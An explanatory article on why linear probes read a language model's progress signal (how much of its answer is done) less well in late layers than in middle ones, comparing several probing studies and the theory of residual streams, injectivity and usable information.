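# Why a model's progress signal can be harder to read in its late layers

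## What a progress probe measures at each layer

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does not have to count its tokens or choose a length in advance, but the numbers it computes while writing contain a rough estimate of how much of the answer is done. Researchers recover part of that estimate with a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes those numbers as input and outputs a progress figure.

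The estimate has practical uses. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, wanted a progress bar for models that reason at length before they answer, so that users know how long to wait. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, were interested in safety, and treat remaining length as a proxy for whether a model has committed to a course of action before writing it out. Operators of model servers also want length forecasts to schedule requests more efficiently.

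A model has dozens of layers, and a probe can take its input from any of them. In several studies, probes work best on the middle layers and less well on later ones, while in others they work about as well on the late layers. How to interpret a difference between layers depends on what the layers contain, what the probe predicts and how the researchers score it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

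A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it takes the prompt plus everything written so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then draws one token and adds it to the text. Generation stops when the sampling rule draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches the operator's length limit.

Within one turn of the loop, the model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it up through the stack of layers. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the state it received:

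h(next layer) = h + f(h)

The f here covers two steps, attention and then a feed-forward network, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out as separate additions. Attention brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward network works on each position alone. In older feed-forward networks, each layer replaced the previous representation instead of adding to it, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

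Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the state after any layer equals the initial vector plus every update so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information along different directions. According to the paper, information a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it.

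After the last layer, the model rescales the state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and turns the resulting scores into next-token probabilities. Pretraining rewards good next-token probabilities but not a readable progress estimate at any layer.

A hidden state can depend only on the text up to its own position. Attention draws on states at the current and all preceding positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), and a mask blocks later ones. The state at the answer's 50th token therefore depends only on the prompt and those first 50 tokens. This still holds when researchers feed a finished answer back through the model in a single pass, as Merzouk and colleagues do to collect their data, because the mask makes the states match those from the original generation.

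### Two targets, both fixed after the fact

The progress label is the share of the final length that the model has produced:

progress label = k / m

where k is the position of the current token and m the final number of tokens. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and have the probe choose a bin. Their m counts the tokens of the reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final response.

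The remaining count is the number of tokens still to come:

r = T − t

where t is the current position and T the total length. Merzouk and colleagues include the end-of-sequence token in T, so r reaches zero exactly there. An answer that hits the length limit has no observed T, and they discard it. With their limit of 1,024 tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, this removed less than half a percent of answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On OpenThoughts-1k, which has long reasoning problems, it removed 37.5% of the training answers. Results on that set describe only the answers short enough to finish.

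For a given response, the two targets contain the same information, since r = m − k, but they weight errors differently. Suppose a response is 200 tokens long. At token 50 the true label is 0.25, and a reading of 0.35 implies a total of about 143 tokens, which is 57 too few. At token 180 the true label is 0.90, and a reading of 0.80 implies a total of 225 tokens, which is 25 too many. The same error of 0.1 in the reading is therefore an error of more than twice as many tokens at token 50 as at token 180.

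Both formulas need the final length, which is unknown until the response ends. At token 50 the model can at best have an estimate of it, because the rest of the response depends on sampling. To measure this uncertainty, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues took 500 maths traces for each of three models, cut each trace at six points and generated eight continuations from every cut. The progress value at the cut depended on which continuation followed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average deviation from the mean was 0.065 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.027 for the larger Qwen3-4B. The hidden state at the cut is identical for all eight continuations, so no probe at any layer can match all eight labels. Merzouk and colleagues ran a similar check from the prompt alone. They sampled ten answers to each GSM8K test question from Llama-3.1-8B, and the length of a typical answer differed from the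 median of the other nine by about 35 tokens.

The text so far completely determines the position k, whereas the total length must be forecast. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, tested how early in the network length is readable in each situation. It regressed the length of the whole response on hidden states at the first generated token, when nearly all of the response is still unwritten, and at the last, when the response is complete. Length was readable from as early as layer 2 at the last token, but only from around layer 10 at the first. A progress label combines position with a forecast of total length, and a good probe score does not show how much each contributed.

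Studies of other kinds of models use related labels. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that controls a robot arm, and defines progress as the share of the movement sequence still remaining, which falls from 1 to 0. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from a fixed row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Its label is the fraction of blanks already filled. This is easier to predict than k/m because the length is set beforehand and the fraction follows from the current text.

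### Training one probe per layer

To train a probe, researchers run the model over many finished responses, store the hidden states and attach the correct label to each. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe then computes

output = w · h + b

that is, it multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. For the remaining count there is one such sum, and training adjusts the weights to make the squared error small. For ten bins there are ten sums, which a softmax function converts into probabilities, and training pushes up the probability of the correct bin. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues started from 25,175 maths questions with one trace per question, setting aside 2,518 of the questions for evaluation.

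The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more flexible one might work out progress for itself from other information in the hidden state, and its score would then reflect its own computation. A linear probe can do little of this, but it can still fit chance patterns in its training data. Merzouk and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on shuffled labels, a check known as a control task. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, the real probe was off by 34.5 tokens on average and the shuffled versions by about 67, barely better than the error of 70 from always guessing the same number.

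Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the practice of fitting a separate probe at every layer of a network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. Separate fitting gives each layer its own best linear reading. A signal may lie along one set of directions at layer 10 and another at layer 30, so reusing the layer-10 weights at layer 30 would make a change of direction look like a loss of signal. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a dip at one layer is unlikely to come from unlucky starting weights.

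Plotting the scores against depth gives a layer profile, but not every probing result includes one. Merzouk and colleagues' main probe takes the concatenated states of all layers as input, which improves the estimate but obscures which layers it comes from. They trained separate probes for each layer only in a side experiment on Qwen3-4B.

The shape of a profile also depends on which vector the probe receives. Text-progress probes usually take the state at a single position, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues average over all the tokens of the robot model's input. Results from ordinary language tasks suggest that this choice can move the peak. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) probed 25 fairly small text models on tasks such as sentiment classification and sentence similarity. The best layer was in the early part of the network in 61.1% of runs when the probe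 received an average over tokens, but late in 66.8% when it received the state of a special summary token.

Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a probing score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. Researchers have read a low score as a sign that the probed property is missing, or that it is present in a form the probe cannot use, but they cannot tell which from the score alone.

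### Reading the scores

Consider the hidden states at token 50 of a 200-token answer (including the end-of-sequence token). The progress label is 50/200 = 0.25, which falls in the third bin (0.2 to 0.3), and the remaining count is 200 − 50 = 150. Suppose the model has 36 layers and researchers have trained a bin probe and a count probe at each of layers 18 and 34. The outputs below are invented.

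| Layer | Bin output | Correct bin? | Error in bins | Count output | Error in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | No | 1 | 130 | 20 |
| 34 | 7 | No | 4 | 60 | 90 |

Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the probe chooses the correct bin. The bins are chosen so that each holds about a tenth of the tokens, so random choice scores 10%. In the example, both layers score zero, although one output is nearly right and the other is far off. Adjacent tokens can also fall in different bins, as tokens 59 and 60 of this answer do.

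Mean absolute error distinguishes the two layers because it averages the size of the misses. Interpreting it requires a baseline, and the unit varies between studies. For errors measured in bins, a probe that always chose the fifth bin would miss by 2.5 bins on average. The best probe of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues finds the correct bin only 35.9% of the time, but it misses by 1.09 bins on average, so many of its wrong answers are close to the correct bin. For errors measured in tokens, the baseline depends on answer length. Merzouk and colleagues report that the best constant guess for Llama-3.1-8B misses by an average of 70 tokens on GSM8K and 188 on OpenThoughts-1k. An error of 60 tokens would therefore be poor on GSM8K but very good on OpenThoughts-1k.

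The third common score, R-squared, has the reference built in:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. One that always outputs the average label scores 0, and one that does worse than that on new data scores below 0. Middling scores make a probe look somewhat more accurate than it is. At an R² of 0.5, the mean squared error is half the variance of the label. If the label is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error is then about 0.2, a fifth of the whole response. Within one layer profile, the responses and labels are the same at every layer, so the baseline is too, and the curve can only move because the states, or the probe's fit to them, have changed.

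In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio first probed, probe error fell with depth. In ResNet-50, it fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. But those probes predicted the same categories as the network itself, and training had pushed the final layers to make those categories easy to read. Training a language model does not push its final layers to make progress easy to read.

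A drop in the probe's performance at late layers still seems odd given the residual stream. A late hidden state is the middle hidden state plus the updates from later layers, so if the middle state holds the progress signal, we might expect a later probe to read it at least as well.

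## How far the signal falls in text-generating models

In some text-generating models, probes on late layers estimate progress slightly worse than probes on middle layers, while in others the two do about equally well. In the best-documented case of a fall, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' probes were 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points less accurate at a late layer than in the middle of the network. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of one of the same models, Qwen3-4B, and reported no decline. Other work on predicting response length is similarly divided.

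### A small fall at three depths

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested three fairly small reasoning models. DeepScaleR-1.5B specialises in maths, while Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B are general-purpose models (the number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). The researchers took roughly 25,000 questions from OpenR1-Math, a public collection of maths problems. They trained and scored the probes on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, and kept all the longer ones for a separate test.

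The researchers probed each model at three depths, about 29%, 57% and 86% of the way through the network, so that they could compare models with different numbers of layers. At each depth they trained a linear probe on the current token's hidden state alone. The results below come from the May 2026 version of the paper and cover traces that the probes had not seen in training. The figure in brackets is the average error in bins, where one bin is a tenth of the trace.

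| Model | 29% depth | 57% depth | 86% depth | Fall in accuracy, 57% to 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 28.5% (1.75) | 30.7% (1.57) | 29.0% (1.70) | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.1% (1.54) | 30.1% (1.43) | 27.7% (1.64) | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% (1.32) | 35.9% (1.09) | 31.8% (1.33) | 4.1 points |

Random choice would score 10%. Above that level, the late probes keep most of the middle probes' accuracy, about 92% in DeepScaleR-1.5B, 88% in Qwen3-0.6B and 84% in Qwen3-4B. The average error also grows in all three models, by 0.13 to 0.24 bins, or 1.3% to 2.4% of the trace's length. For Qwen3-4B, which has the most accurate middle probe, the late probe's error is 22% larger than the middle probe's.

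Probes on the early layers do about as badly as probes on the late ones. The late probe is half a point better than the early one in DeepScaleR-1.5B and slightly worse in the two Qwen models. The middle probe does only a little better than either, so most of the readable signal is present at all three depths.

The two sides of the hump may have different causes. At 29% depth, a model may not yet have computed how long its response is likely to be. The first-token length signal in *LARFT* appeared only around layer 10, which is also about 29% depth in the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. This explanation cannot apply at 86% depth, because by then the model has already done all the computation that produced the middle-layer state.

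These results don't cover the last seventh of each network, about five layers in Qwen3-4B. Those layers finish computing the next-token prediction, so the signal could fall more steeply there. In the robot model that Bhardwaj and colleagues probed, the progress signal stays level through the deep layers and collapses only at the last one. A text model could behave the same way, or its signal could recover after 86% depth.

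The same paper contains several other comparisons between middle and late layers, and most of them point the same way:

- Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained another set of probes that also received the hidden states of the last two prompt tokens. Their accuracy falls by 1.4, 1.9 and 3.6 points in the three models.
- On the traces longer than 16,000 tokens, the token-only probe falls from 25.2% to 19.6% in Qwen3-0.6B and from 21.2% to 18.6% in Qwen3-4B. In DeepScaleR-1.5B it scores about 13% at every depth, too close to chance for a fall to show.
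- The researchers also ran the trained probes on new traces from three maths benchmarks, written by fine-tuned versions of the models. On traces under 16,000 tokens, the average error of the token-only probe rises from 15.9% to 17.7% of the trace for DeepScaleR-1.5B, and from 21.1% to 22.3% for Qwen3-0.6B.

On benchmark traces longer than 16,000 tokens, however, some probes are more accurate at the late layer than at the middle one. In DeepScaleR-1.5B, the token-only probe's error falls from 33.5% at the middle layer to 32.0% at the late one. In Qwen3-0.6B, the error of the probe that also receives the prompt tokens falls from 21.8% to 15.2%, although the token-only probe's error rises from 15.2% to 18.6% on the same traces. These results come from only 36 traces for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 30 for Qwen3-0.6B.

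### Whether the fall exceeds noise

A fall of two points could be an accident of which questions ended up in the evaluation set. The paper gives no error bars for its probes, but the number of evaluation traces allows a rough estimate. If a probe is right with probability p on each of n independent observations, the standard error of its accuracy is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With an accuracy of 30% and 2,000 observations, this comes to about one percentage point.

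Choosing n is the hard part, because the evaluation traces contain a very large number of tokens, but tokens from the same trace are not independent. For example, a probe that underestimates a trace's total length is likely to be wrong over long stretches. A cautious approach is to count each trace as a single observation, which gives 2,385 observations for DeepScaleR-1.5B, 2,476 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1,878 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B has fewer because it ran past 16,000 tokens on 640 of the 2,518 evaluation questions that all three models answered.

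For the difference between two layers, the errors of both accuracies matter:

standard error of the fall = √(a² + b² − 2ρab)

where a and b are the standard errors at the middle and late layers, and ρ is the correlation between the two probes' scores across traces. If the researchers had scored the two probes on different traces, ρ would be zero. In fact they scored both on the same traces, and a trace that is hard for one probe is probably hard for the other. A paired test makes use of this. It takes the difference between the two scores on each trace and measures how much those differences vary, so that the shared difficulty cancels out. The paper does not give scores trace by trace, so the value of 0.5 for ρ in the table is only an illustration.

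| Model | Fall (points) | Standard error, ρ = 0 | Fall ÷ standard error | Standard error, ρ = 0.5 | Fall ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.7 | 1.32 | 1.3 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4 | 1.29 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 | 1.54 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 3.8 |

Researchers conventionally treat a difference of about two standard errors or more as unlikely to be chance. Without pairing, only Qwen3-4B's fall is that large. With a correlation of 0.5, Qwen3-0.6B's is too, and DeepScaleR-1.5B's is just under. The three falls together are stronger evidence than any one of them. They average 2.7 points, with a standard error of 0.8 even without pairing. That standard error assumes the three models are independent, which is only roughly true because they answered the same questions.

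The true noise is probably smaller than these figures. Counting a trace as one observation means assuming the probe is entirely right or entirely wrong on it. But each trace passes through all ten bins, and the probe will usually be right on some of them. If accuracy on single traces typically varied by 15 points around the average, the standard error at one layer would be about 0.3 points instead of one.

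Two things, however, add uncertainty. Averaging over tokens gives long traces more weight, which reduces the effective number of traces, and the calculation leaves out any variation from retraining the probes. Even so, the fall in Qwen3-4B is very likely real, and the one in Qwen3-0.6B probably is. Taken alone, the fall in DeepScaleR-1.5B could be due to chance.

### A full sweep with no reported decline

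Merzouk and colleagues ran most of their experiments on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. They used seven datasets, ranging from simple counting exercises to trivia and competition maths. These experiments used the all-layers probe, so they don't give a layer profile.

The profile comes from a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, which has 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer, from the initial token vectors to the final hidden state, to predict the number of tokens remaining. The error is high in the early layers, drops mostly in the middle third of the network, and levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The researchers don't mention a rise in error after that.

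This is hard to reconcile with the other result for Qwen3-4B. If the error rose by 22% between the middle and late layers, as Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found, an error of 80 tokens would grow to about 98. That rise would be easy to see in a curve that otherwise levels off, though a rise of two or three tokens could go unmentioned.

The flat curve would be more informative with a baseline for Qwen3-4B. The best constant guess on GSM8K is off by 70 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, 92 for Mistral-7B and 124 for Olmo-3-7B, but the paper doesn't report this figure for Qwen3-4B. If it is near 90, a single-layer probe with an error of 80 is only slightly better than a constant guess, and there is little signal for late layers to lose. If it is near 120, the late layers still carry a substantial signal.

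Merzouk and colleagues note that earlier work placed the best layers further down, and conclude that the signal's location depends on the experimental setup.

### Other evidence from response length

The earlier work they refer to is *Don't Stop Me Now* by Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), who wanted servers to prioritize requests with few tokens left to generate. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and 1,000 prompts from the Alpaca set of everyday instructions. At each layer, they trained a small neural network to predict the number of tokens left, using ten equal bins between 0 and 512. Layers 10 to 15 gave the most accurate predictions, and the researchers chose layer 11.

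They describe this comparison as preliminary. They then collected more than 7 million training examples, but only from layers 10 to 15, so they never trained a late-layer probe on the larger set. Apart from accuracy, layer 11 also suited their purpose because a processor can compute the length prediction from it while the model is still running the layers above.

In a broader study, *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern. They tested whether hidden states at the end of a prompt already contain information about the response to come, using four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions. Two of their targets, the length of the response and the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution, are close to progress. To get more training data, they also cut responses off at random points and labelled each cut with what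 was still to come.

For both targets, the probes do poorly on early layers and best on middle ones, and their scores "partially diminish in final layers". The paper plots the scores but gives no number for the decline.

Dong and colleagues also probed for content that would appear later in the response, such as the animal a story would introduce or the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Probes for this content did best on later layers, so the late layers were not harder to probe in general. They also chose the probe size separately for each layer, so an unsuitable size is unlikely to explain why the probes for length and step count did worse on late layers.

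A more recent paper, *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), predicted answer length on GSM8K from five layers of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B and found almost no difference between them. Both scores, mean absolute error and root-mean-square error, are in tokens. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses.

| Layer | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
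|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9 ± 1.8 | 110.2 ± 2.5 |
| 8 | 81.3 ± 1.5 | 97.5 ± 1.8 |
| 12 | 70.3 ± 1.2 | 93.5 ± 1.5 |
| 16 | 70.8 ± 1.4 | 94.3 ± 1.6 |
| 24 (final) | 73.9 ± 2.1 | 93.0 ± 2.8 |

Layer 12's mean absolute error is 3.7 tokens lower than the final layer's, or about 5%. That gap is about one and a half times the combined spread of the two results, so it may be chance. The final layer's root-mean-square error is lower by half a token, well within the spread. If both differences are real, the final layer's predictions are typically slightly worse but include fewer very large misses. These results include the last layer and show no collapse there.

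Xie and colleagues cited this near tie to justify using the final layer in all their other experiments, where it worked well. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method had an average error of 103 tokens, compared with 138 for Shahout and colleagues' method. This shows that a final-layer predictor can be competitive, but not that final layers are better, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, also used the final layer. They trained a linear probe to predict the progress label in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The probe tracked progress well enough to drive a progress bar, and a small neural network did no better.

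The researchers did not compare layers. They chose the final one partly because it has taken in information from all the layers before it. That reasoning assumes that later layers add information without making older information harder to read, which is the point in question. They also used only 30 problems with five responses each for each model and dataset, and kept about a fifth of them for testing. The study shows that a linear probe can read progress at the final layer, but a probe on a middle layer might have done better.

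### Why the profiles differ

| Study | Model | Data | Target | Probe | Layers | Late compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | Maths traces up to 16,000 tokens | Progress label, ten bins | Linear | 29%, 57% and 86% depth | Accuracy 1.7 to 4.1 points lower |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K answers up to 1,024 tokens | Remaining count | Linear | All | Level, at an error of about 80 tokens |
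| Shahout and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca instructions | Remaining count, ten bins | Small neural network | All 32 | Worse; layers 10 to 15 best |
| Dong and colleagues | Four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions | Chat and maths prompts | Response length, reasoning steps | Small neural network | Across the network | Partly lower; no figure given |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | Response length | Bin probabilities, averaged into a length | 1, 8, 12, 16 and 24 of 24 | Near tie |
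| Eisenstadt and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Llama-8B | GSM8K and Math500 | Progress label | Linear | Final only | Not compared |

The model alone cannot explain how far the signal falls, because Qwen3-4B shows both the clearest fall and the clearest plateau. The model still seems to matter somewhat, since the fall in Qwen3-4B is more than twice as large as in DeepScaleR-1.5B with the same method and questions.

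The type of probe does not explain why the results differ either. Linear probes produced both the fall and the plateau in Qwen3-4B. Small neural networks can use more complicated patterns than linear probes, but they also did best on middle layers in the work of Shahout and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues.

The sampling of layers does not resolve the conflict either. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found their fall at 86% depth, and the sweep by Merzouk and colleagues includes that depth. Sparse sampling leaves the size of the fall uncertain, because the true peak and the lowest late point may be at layers that were not sampled, but it cannot create a difference between two sampled layers.

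The target is a better candidate for explaining the difference, since in Qwen3-4B the fall appeared with the progress label and the plateau with the remaining count. The squared error that Merzouk and colleagues used in training also gives most weight to large misses in tokens, whereas a bin probe puts traces of 500 and 15,000 tokens on the same scale. A late layer could lose information needed for one target and keep what the other needs. Across all the studies, however, the target does not predict the result. The remaining count gave a plateau in one study and a middle peak in another, and response length gave a near tie in one and a partial decline in another.

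Response length is the other large difference between the two experiments on Qwen3-4B. One used answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and the other used traces of up to 16,000. Short answers may favour late layers because a larger share of their tokens is near the end. There, the model has to give a high probability to the end-of-sequence token, so its last layers must contain information about the approaching end. The final 20 tokens make up 10% of a 200-token answer but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token trace.

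An example from Merzouk and colleagues fits this idea, although it comes from their all-layers probe. As Qwen3-4B wrote what looked like a final answer, the probe's estimate of the remaining length fell below 10 tokens, when about 800 actually remained. The model then wrote "Wait" and continued. The estimate seems to have followed signs of an ending. If such signs are especially clear in late layers, better estimates near the end of an answer could offset worse ones elsewhere and keep the average error level. Nobody has tested this by scoring each layer separately on the beginning, middle and end of an answer.

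How researchers build the probe's input can also matter more than the layer. Xie and colleagues predict length from a weighted average of the prompt's hidden states, with more weight on tokens where the model is unsure what comes next. On Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 103 tokens with this weighted average, 127 with only the last token, and 155 with a plain average. In their smaller model, the error differed by less than 4 tokens between the middle and final layers. Comparing the best layers from studies that use different inputs therefore gives weak evidence about the effect of depth.

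The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to train probes for both targets at all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, using the same short and long responses. Scores for each response would then allow a paired test of each late layer against the middle ones, a comparison that none of the six studies made.

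## What can be lost between layers, in theory

A probe may score lower on a late layer because information about progress is missing, or because the information is there but the probe cannot use it. Mathematical results about transformers suggest that hidden states lose very little information in the strict sense, so a drop in score across layers mostly reflects what a linear probe can use.

### Information at one position

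The data processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory. Suppose X is some data, Y is a label, and t is any way of processing the data. Then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, processing can discard information about a label but cannot add any.

In a language model, the inequality applies to all the hidden states at a layer taken together. The states at positions 1 to 50 after layer 10 determine the states at those positions after layer 11, so the whole set cannot gain information about progress from one layer to the next. A probe that could use all the information in the set could not score higher at a later layer than at an earlier one.

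Most progress probes read the state at a single position, though, and attention adds content to that state from other positions. In models such as Qwen3 and Llama, the initial vector depends only on the token itself, because these models bring in position during attention. The word "the" has the same initial vector at token 5 and at token 180, so that vector reveals almost nothing about progress. After one layer of attention, the state can contain information about the prompt and earlier tokens. A single state can therefore gain information with depth, but it can also lose some, for example if a layer cancels content that survives at other positions. The inequality allows both, but no state can contain more information about progress than the text so far.

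### Different texts give different states

Some parts of a transformer, considered alone, destroy information. Before each attention and feed-forward step, the model rescales the state to a standard size, so a vector and twice that vector give almost the same result. An update can also cancel the state it is added to.

Even so, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a whole model almost always gives different final states to different texts. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The proof has four main conditions:

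- The model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.
- Its components are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU and SiLU meet this condition.
- Its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different texts have different states at their last token, with probability one.

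The proof starts with the squared distance between the final states of two texts, treated as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. It cannot be zero for all weights, because some weights separate the two texts, for example by making an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in the set where the distance is zero. Gradient descent almost never maps a region with volume onto a set without any, so training doesn't move the weights into that set either.

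*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately. The argument also applies at every position in a response, because later tokens cannot affect an earlier token's state, so each token is effectively the last one of the text so far.

Real models don't meet all of the proof's conditions. Von Strauss notes that it does not cover ReLU activation functions, clipped gradients or low-precision training. Tests on real models nevertheless agree with it. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart in the middle and 0.620 apart at the end. The vectors themselves also grow, so the larger distances don't mean that late layers separate texts better. When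 von Strauss corrected for vector length in other Llama and Qwen models, the separation stayed roughly stable across layers. It took rounding the states to 4 bits, a severe distortion, to make some texts share a state, mostly in deeper layers.

If every text has its own state, a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the state and use it to make the best possible progress forecast. The forecast would be equally good at every layer after the first attention step, so the reader's layer profile would be flat. If a real profile falls, it must be because a limited reader can't use the later states as well as the earlier ones.

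Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem holds even for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about response length. A state can therefore identify the text without containing a ready-made progress estimate. Their conclusion that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing" is true only in this weak sense of information.

Recovering the text from a single state is also difficult in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error. But it used the states at every position of a layer, whereas a progress probe usually receives only one. They left developing an efficient method for a single state to future work.

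### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a kind of information that depends on the reader's abilities. They start with a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor f receives an input x and gives a probability to each possible label. Its loss on one example is −log f[x](y), which is large if it gave the true label y a low probability. The lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach is

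H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average loss when the predictor receives no input and has to make the same guess every time. Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose a probe classifies progress into ten equally common bins. Without any input, the best possible loss is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the best linear probe on some layer has an average loss of 2.50 bits, that layer contains 0.82 bits of linearly usable information about progress.

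If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. For linear probes that minimise squared error, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals R² times the variance of the label. That variance is the same at every layer, so R² and linearly usable information have the same shape across layers. Accuracy is a rougher guide because it ignores how much probability the probe gave to the correct bin.

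Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in the strict sense, but an ordinary reader can learn something only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. The first half of a network may similarly create usable information about progress by turning the text so far into a length estimate that a linear probe can read. Later layers can then make the estimate unreadable to the probe without losing information about the text.

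A probe's best possible score can fall from one layer to the next only if the layer changes the states in a way that a weighted sum cannot reverse. Rotating or stretching the states would not lower it, because a probe trained afresh at each layer can reverse those changes through its own weights.

### Where the model uses each state

These results describe what a probe could find at each layer. Whether it is useful for a model to keep a progress estimate in its late layers depends on which later computations use the states there.

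A middle-layer state affects later layers at the same position through the residual stream, and attention in the next layer makes it available to every later position. The state after the last layer goes only to the output matrix. Since no attention step follows, that state can affect later positions only through the token sampled from the resulting probabilities.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe the effect of this on training. The total training loss is the sum of the losses at each position:

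total loss = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The loss at position 80 depends partly on states the model computed at position 50. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position 50 to improve predictions at position 80 as well as the prediction of token 51. The exception is the final state at position 50, which affects only the prediction of token 51.

A model may compute something at one position only because it will help at later ones, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Alternatively, later positions may benefit from information the model computed anyway to predict the next token, which they call breadcrumbs. To compare the two, they trained a GPT-2 model without the part of the training signal that rewards pre-caching. Its loss was 3.40, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary model and 5.33 for one that could not use earlier positions at all. Breadcrumbs therefore accounted for most of the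 benefit of using earlier positions, though pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

A model might use a progress estimate to choose the next token, in which case the estimate has to affect the late layers in some way. If the model stores the estimate only for later positions, it doesn't need to be preserved in the last layers.

In the middle of a response, progress probably has little effect on the next token. At token 50, the best next word will often be the same whether 150 or 250 tokens remain. Near the end, progress matters much more, because the model has to predict the end-of-sequence token at the right moment. Training therefore pushes the model to represent an approaching ending in its final state, but does little to make that state distinguish 30% progress from 50%. Progress can also affect wording earlier on, for example when a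 model begins its last paragraph with "Finally", but the final state can favour that word without containing a progress figure.

The incentive to keep reusable information may weaken well before the last layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had very little effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Later positions seem to get most of the information they use from the first half. The experiment used only ten maths questions, but its result fits a progress signal that starts to decline before the output step.

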